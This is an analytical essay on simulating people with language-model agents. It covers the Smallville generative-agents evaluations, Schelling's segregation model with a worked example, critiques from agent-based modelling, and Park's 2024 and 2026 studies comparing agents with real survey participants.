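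Each question got five answers. One came from the full architecture, and three came from ablations, versions with some of the memory removed. A crowdworker who had watched a replay of the resident's life wrote the fifth in character. The researchers recruited 100 people, who each watched a replay of one resident's life and ranked the answers to five questions by believability. They converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games.

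| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory of any kind | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. The agents' answers show what memory and reflection contributed. Without her memories, an animator named Abigail denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv. Maria had talked with Wolfgang many times, but without reflection she had no idea what he might like for his birthday. With reflection, she suggested something on mathematical music composition.

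The paper also reports an effect size of 8.16 standard deviations between the full architecture and the version without memory. This figure can mislead because the standard deviations measure the remaining uncertainty in each TrueSkill rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in, rather than how much the raters disagreed. (The usual formula also gives about 12, not 8.16, from the published ratings.) Estimated win rates are more informative, and they point to a large benefit from memory and a real but smaller one from reflection. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, as an average rating of about 25 suggests, the full architecture would beat the version without memory about 93% of the time and the version without reflection about 69% of the time.

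Park and colleagues included the crowdworkers as a check on basic competence, not as the best that people can do, so beating them means less than it seems to. The researchers had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers because they were incoherent or out of character. A novelist or an Oz author might have done much better.

All three ablations used the same language model as the full architecture, so the experiment provides good evidence for the memory design but very little about whether language models improved on what came before. Nobody interviewed a Soar agent or a Sim, and neither could have answered most of the questions without much extra work. That partly supports Park's point about breadth, but it also means the test suited systems that produce fluent text. The eight judges who rated the Quakebot had watched it play, whereas Park's raters ranked what residents said about their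 lives.

### Two days in the town

In the second evaluation, Park and colleagues looked at what the residents did together. At the start, only Isabella knew about her party, and only Sam, a resident running for mayor, knew about his candidacy. Two days later, 13 of the 25 residents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. The researchers traced each case back to a conversation in the resident's memory, so none of these residents had made it up. Of the 300 possible pairs of residents, about 50 knew of each other at the start (a share of 0.167) and 222 did at the end (0.74).

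Five of the 12 residents who had heard about the party came. Of the seven who stayed away, three gave a reason, such as Rajiv's upcoming art show. The other four said they were interested but never planned to go. This could be a failure of the architecture or a realistic imitation of how people behave.

The researchers gave Isabella the idea for the party and gave Maria a crush on Klaus, but they did not script Maria's invitation to him. When Park retold the story to Sequoia Capital, he said Isabella came up with the party herself, which makes the agents sound a little more spontaneous than they were.

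The residents made several kinds of mistakes. Sometimes the program retrieved only part of what a resident needed. Tom was unsure whether there was a party, even though he was certain that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. Residents seldom invented whole events, but they did embellish. Isabella added that Sam would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, because the language model had mixed him up with the 18th-century economist. The broad knowledge that helps a resident deal with unforeseen situations can also introduce false details about its life.

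The politeness that Park described to PC Gamer also caused mistakes. Mei made formal small talk with her own husband. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading that had nothing to do with her interests, and later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that this behavior came from the language model's tuning, which also made the architecture possible.

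Some residents entered shops after closing time. Some also walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dormitory, because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people. The researchers suggest describing the room as a "one-person bathroom". This would probably work, but a designer would again be writing some of the behaviour by hand and, as in The Sims, storing the instructions for using an object in the object.

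The two-day simulation was a short test of whether a character stays consistent over a long life, and it cost thousands of dollars in language model fees. Neither evaluation tested accuracy, because Smallville's residents don't represent real people whose behaviour could be compared with theirs. Park made that comparison in a later study of 1,052 people.

### Behaviour without structured reasoning

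Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite Smallville in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* and argue that plausible behaviour isn't enough when people use simulations to study society. A language model can write a convincing opinion without holding any beliefs that lead to it. When asked how the opinion would change in different circumstances, the model tends to reword what it said before. In their example of a simulated town meeting on flood insurance, agents representing renters, planners, and rural and coastal residents all agree on a subsidy without mentioning the displacement and lost income that should worry some of them.

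Li and colleagues propose instead to interview people about why they hold a view and turn the answers into a diagram of causes. In their example, a person's opposition to surveillance cameras depends partly on how transparent the authorities are about using the footage. Raising transparency in the diagram lowers the probability of privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3 and the probability of opposition from 0.7 to 0.2. A researcher can follow each link, much as one could follow the rules that fired in Soar. In effect, they want to bring back Newell's concern with process.

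Li and colleagues consider the reply that people also invent reasons for their opinions afterwards. They answer that human excuses at least draw on existing memories and values. To some extent, a Smallville resident's reasons do too. Its memories persist, its reflections list the observations behind them, and the ablations show that removing memories makes its answers less believable. This is probably the best defence of Park's design, but it is incomplete. The language model writes those lists of evidence, and the evaluations didn't check whether Klaus would stop thinking himself dedicated to research if the supporting memories were removed. Sumers and colleagues also observed that work on language agents had mostly focused on adding memories and had neglected changing or deleting them. A resident who learned that an old conclusion was wrong might well keep it alongside the correction.

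How much this criticism matters depends on the use. A game character can do without a traceable chain of beliefs. A forecaster can compare an agent's answers with what people did and, if they match often enough, may not care how the agent arrived at them. The criticism is most serious when someone wants to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, because there is no record to check the answers against. Li and colleagues haven't shown that their diagrams would do better there, since they offer a framework and a worked example but no experiment comparing the framework's predictions with those of an agent like Smallville's.

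## Agent-based models and the simulation of real people

Agent-based modellers have long wanted to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, and Park increasingly describes his work as a continuation of that tradition. In 2023 he and his coauthors organised their related work around human-AI interaction, believable agents and language models. *A Tour of Simulations* (2024), the opening lecture of his Stanford course, still begins with The Sims and The Matrix, but it traces the history of simulation through game theory, cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to their neighbours) and agent-based models. Later in the course Park predicted that if the field ever won a Nobel Prize, the work behind it would be "akin to" Thomas Schelling's and would probably appear in about eight years. In an August 2026 interview for Latent Space's *Simulation*, he named Schelling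 as a scholar who had deeply inspired him when he entered the field.

### Schelling's board

Schelling's 1971 model shows how a town can become racially segregated. Residents of two colours live on a board of squares, and each moves to an empty square if too few residents on adjoining squares share its colour. Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, calls the model a pioneering example of its kind and notes that Schelling did his early experiments without a computer.

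A small board is enough to show the effect. Suppose reds (R) and blues (B) fill a four-by-four board, alternating like the squares of a chessboard, and a resident is content if at least a third of its neighbours, counting diagonals, match its colour. Everyone is content at first. Then two residents leave the middle.

| | After two leave | After four moves | After six moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | R B R B | B B R R | B B R R |
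| Row 2 | B · · R | B · R R | B · R R |
| Row 3 | R B R B | B B R · | B B R R |
| Row 4 | B R B R | B R B R | B B · R |

Four of the remaining 14 are now discontented. The red in the top left corner has two neighbours, both blue, so it moves to the right-hand gap. The blue in the top right corner moves to the top left corner. The red at the left end of the third row then moves to the top right corner, and the blue at the right end of that row moves to the left end.

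These moves affect two residents of the bottom row who had been content with two matching neighbours out of five. The red resident now has one out of five and the blue resident has one out of four, so both move too. After that, nobody else needs to move. The average share of matching neighbours has risen from 33% to 86%, although no resident required more than a third.

Park told Latent Space that Schelling's result surprised people who had assumed that segregation came from overt racism. He also credits the model with Schelling's Nobel Prize, though the 2005 award was for game theory. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) object in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that the model makes segregation look natural and leaves out structural racism, white flight and redlining (the denial of loans to Black neighbourhoods). The model proves that a mild preference is enough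 to divide a town, but not that such a preference divided any real town.

In the 1990s Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell extended the method to artificial societies, whose members live off a landscape of renewable resources. They generated trade networks, epidemics and unequal distributions of wealth from simple rules. They also joined archaeologists in trying to reproduce 500 years of population and settlement among the Anasazi of Long House Valley, and could compare their results with the historical record.

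### One definition for games and social science

Park's opening lecture defines a simulation broadly enough to cover all of these. The state of the world at time t is

W(t) = (S_E(t), S_A1(t), …, S_AN(t))

where S_E is the state of the environment and the other terms are the states of the N agents. To get the world at t + 1, the program applies the rules of the environment and the behaviour of each agent to the world at t, and then repeats the process.

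On Schelling's board, the agents' states are their colours and positions, and their behaviour is the one-third rule. In The Sims, the environment includes the fridge and the sofa, the agents' states include hunger and energy, and their behaviour is to pick one of the best-scoring actions. In Smallville, the agents' behaviour comes from a language model and a memory. By this definition, a generative agent is an old kind of simulated person with a new way of choosing what to do. However, the definition leaves out the simulation's purpose, so it covers both games and scientific models, which need to meet very different standards.

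Park says traditional simulations are simple and interpretable but oversimplify people. He describes generative simulations as open-ended and better at capturing nuance, but says their weakness is complexity. In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), he and his coauthors add that hand-written rules limit the situations in which an agent can act.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

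Epstein holds that a model explains something partly because it is simple. He took the word "generative" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who looked for the smallest set of rules that could produce the sentences of a language. In "generative agents", the word refers instead to the generative model, with billions of parameters, that produces the agents' behaviour.

Epstein's motto is that if you didn't grow a pattern, you didn't explain its emergence. Growing a pattern isn't enough to explain it, though, because a model can produce the right pattern in an absurd way. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by starting with the tip, then adding a few outer branches, then a chunk of root. No fern grows like that, but someone who saw only the finished picture couldn't tell how it was drawn.

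Language models make this problem harder. If a generative version of Schelling's board divided by colour, the residents' reactions to one another might be the cause. But the model was also trained on a great deal of text about segregated cities, and perhaps about Schelling, so it might simply be reproducing what was in that text. Larooij and Törnberg raise this possibility for simulations of historical events and social networks. On the original board, a researcher can change "a third" to "a half" and know that nothing else has changed, but they can't be sure of that when they reword a prompt.

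Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 generative simulations in which agents interact. As a main test, 12 studies relied on the judgement of people or another language model, often about whether the behaviour was believable; 14 looked for a loose resemblance to some well-known social pattern; and 12 compared the results with data from people. Some studies used more than one main test. In one comparison with human behaviour, agents on a simulated Reddit followed the crowd after an early like or dislike, as people do, but more strongly.

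The older models also have a poor record. Larooij and Törnberg report that modellers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, that other researchers could almost never replicate the results, and that some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. In a later essay, *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein asks for "cognitively plausible" agents with emotions, limited reasoning and susceptibility to other people's influence, a standard that red and blue dots hardly meet. The modellers' strongest argument is therefore that they can trace a result to its cause, which could still be possible with somewhat richer agents but mostly isn't with a language model.

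### Simulations that converge and simulations that diverge

In the first of two 2024 lectures, *Generative Agent-Based Models*, Park asked his students whether generative simulations would settle into stable patterns, as the older models often had. The second, *Equilibria and Butterflies*, deals with chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. He asked what might make a real election turn out differently from the simulated one that Sam won in Smallville. He warned the class that he had already taught them everything the field knew and was now offering conjectures.

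One conjecture was that society's hardest problems call for many "relatively simple cognitive units" that produce complex results together, rather than a single complex reasoner. This keeps Schelling's idea that the pattern comes from the interaction, but a unit that contains a language model is simple only compared with a society.

By 2026 Park had a more definite answer. He told Sequoia Capital that some simulations converge, so moderate errors in the agents don't matter much. In a simulated social network, for example, a few people always end up with far more connections than the rest. He said other simulations diverge, such as those of an election or the events that led to the First World War. He would run each of these perhaps 100 times and report how often each outcome occurred.

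Schelling's model can do either. If the first red on the small board had taken the left-hand gap and the first blue the right-hand one, everyone would have been content after two moves, and the board would have kept its chessboard pattern, with two corners missing. On large boards such accidents tend to average out, and most runs from a random start end in segregation.

The distinction is useful for deciding what to ask of a simulation, but it doesn't answer Epstein. If hubs appear in a network almost regardless of how its members behave, they are weak evidence that the members behave like people. Repeated runs have a similar limitation. If Sam won 70 of 100 simulated elections, the 95% confidence interval for his chances would be about 61% to 79%. That range covers only the variation between runs, and would miss an error shared by all of them, such as every resident being too polite to vote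 against an acquaintance.

### Comparing agents with the people they represent

Schelling's dots didn't have to resemble real people, because a reader could see exactly what the dots did and judge the mechanism. Nobody can inspect a language model this way, so trust in it has to depend on how well its output matches real people. Bates's illusion of life isn't enough, because an agent can give a convincing answer that the person it represents would never give. Park said in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), "If you're designing a new policy, you want your simulations to be accurate."

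In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 real Americans to measure accuracy. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which began by asking for their life story. The interviewer followed a script written by sociologists and made up its own follow-up questions. The researchers then put the whole transcript, 6,491 words on average, into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to answer as that person.

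The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything, to measure how consistent their own responses were. On the survey, the agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, while the participants matched 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the reported result of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns against reading this as the share of answers the agents got right. Random guessing would have matched 27%, and agents given only demographic facts scored 71% after the same division.

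In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study. They used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

| What the model received | Survey answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| (People, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 100% |

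In the revision, survey answers alone worked as well as the interview. The interview had done better in 2024, but in that comparison the researchers withheld every survey answer in the same category as the question. This time they withheld only the survey questions being asked. The new result weakens the case that a life story is special, at least for predicting attitudes.

The agents did worse on economic games, such as one in which a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the participants' choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21 on average. The interview agents' predictions had an error of 0.28, the same as predicting the average choice for everybody, and adding survey answers raised it to 0.29. The two-hour life-story interviews therefore didn't help predict how people would play, partly because the agents leaned towards whatever earned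 the most.

In the revision, the best-informed agents exaggerated the experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9. The experiments had looked better in 2024, when the agents reproduced the same four of five results as the participants and their effect sizes correlated with the participants' at 0.98. But a correlation can be high even if every simulated effect is several times too large.

Agents can predict individuals well and still make up an unrealistic population. The best-informed agents' answers varied only 87% as much as the participants' did. Their attitudes also followed their ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. In a simulated town, that could produce political camps that the real town doesn't have. The study didn't test for this because its agents never talked to one another, so it provides good evidence about individuals'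 answers but very little about how a society of such agents would behave.

Other researchers have been more sceptical. Peng and colleagues, whose 2026 paper calls digital twins "funhouse mirrors", found that agents built from demographic facts resemble a generic respondent more than the person they stand for. Park and colleagues reproduced this finding, but found the opposite for agents given interviews and survey answers, which matched their own person 73% of the time and the generic respondent 64%. The Pew Research Center's September 2026 report, *Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really*, was also sceptical.

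### What Park thinks is missing in 2026

Park now says that language models have reached a plateau in simulating people. He told Sequoia Capital that the models' developers want rational machines that excel at problems with right answers, whereas people are often irrational and differ in their tastes. As an example, he told Latent Space that he used to walk 40 minutes home from Stanford because it helped him think. A model asked how to get home would probably suggest an Uber or a bus.

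His other explanation is that the models learn from web text, which mostly records what people say, and this can differ from what they do. In 2023 he and his coauthors argued that a language model had learned enough about human behaviour from such text to produce plausible actions if an architecture gave it the right memories. He still considers the models a good foundation, but he now thinks that prompting can't teach a model how people behave if it hasn't already learned this, and that some of the work requires changing the model itself.

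The revised study partly supports this. With interviews alone, the agents matched 68.85% of survey answers using GPT-4o in 2024 and 69.4% using a much stronger model in 2026, although the questions changed, which makes the comparison inexact. Given only demographic facts, the newer model also made the simulated people more alike than GPT-4o had. Park's larger claim has less evidence. He told Latent Space that leading models may be only 20 or 30% accurate on unusual groups of people and perhaps 50 to 60% accurate on the general population, where 85% is possible. He cited no published test for those figures, and his company, Simile, sells an alternative.

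Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, according to 20VC's *Simile CEO* (2026). It recruits people from the population a customer wants to understand, collects data from them and builds agents that the customer can question. Customers use the agents to test product ideas and rehearse earnings calls. Simile is also training its own models on interviews, records of behaviour such as purchases, and randomised trials, in which researchers change one thing and measure the effect. In some of its experiments, people shop in an online store and receive what they buy, so their choices have consequences.

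Park values the trials most because customers want to know how to change the future, not just what it will be. Epstein likewise argues that designing a policy requires understanding what motivates individuals. But a model trained on trials might predict that a discount will raise sales without offering a mechanism to examine.

Simile checks its simulations by comparing the spread of simulated answers with the spread of real ones. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total. If 50%, 30% and 20% of simulated customers chose three products, and the real figures were 40%, 35% and 25%, the result would be 0.10. Park regards anything below 0.15 as quite strong evidence for a decision. The company chose this threshold itself, and a simulation could meet it while assigning the wrong choices to individual people.

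Park says that Simile's models improve predictably with more human data and computing power, so he sees the plateau as a limit of current training and not of language models in general. In a small test of that idea in the revised study, Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' own answers. Across eight measures of distortion, such as too little variety and exaggerated effects, the trained model typically closed 69% of the gap between demographic agents and real people, compared with 53.5% for the best prompted agents. It also reduced the error on the economic games to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and its players were now too generous instead of too selfish.
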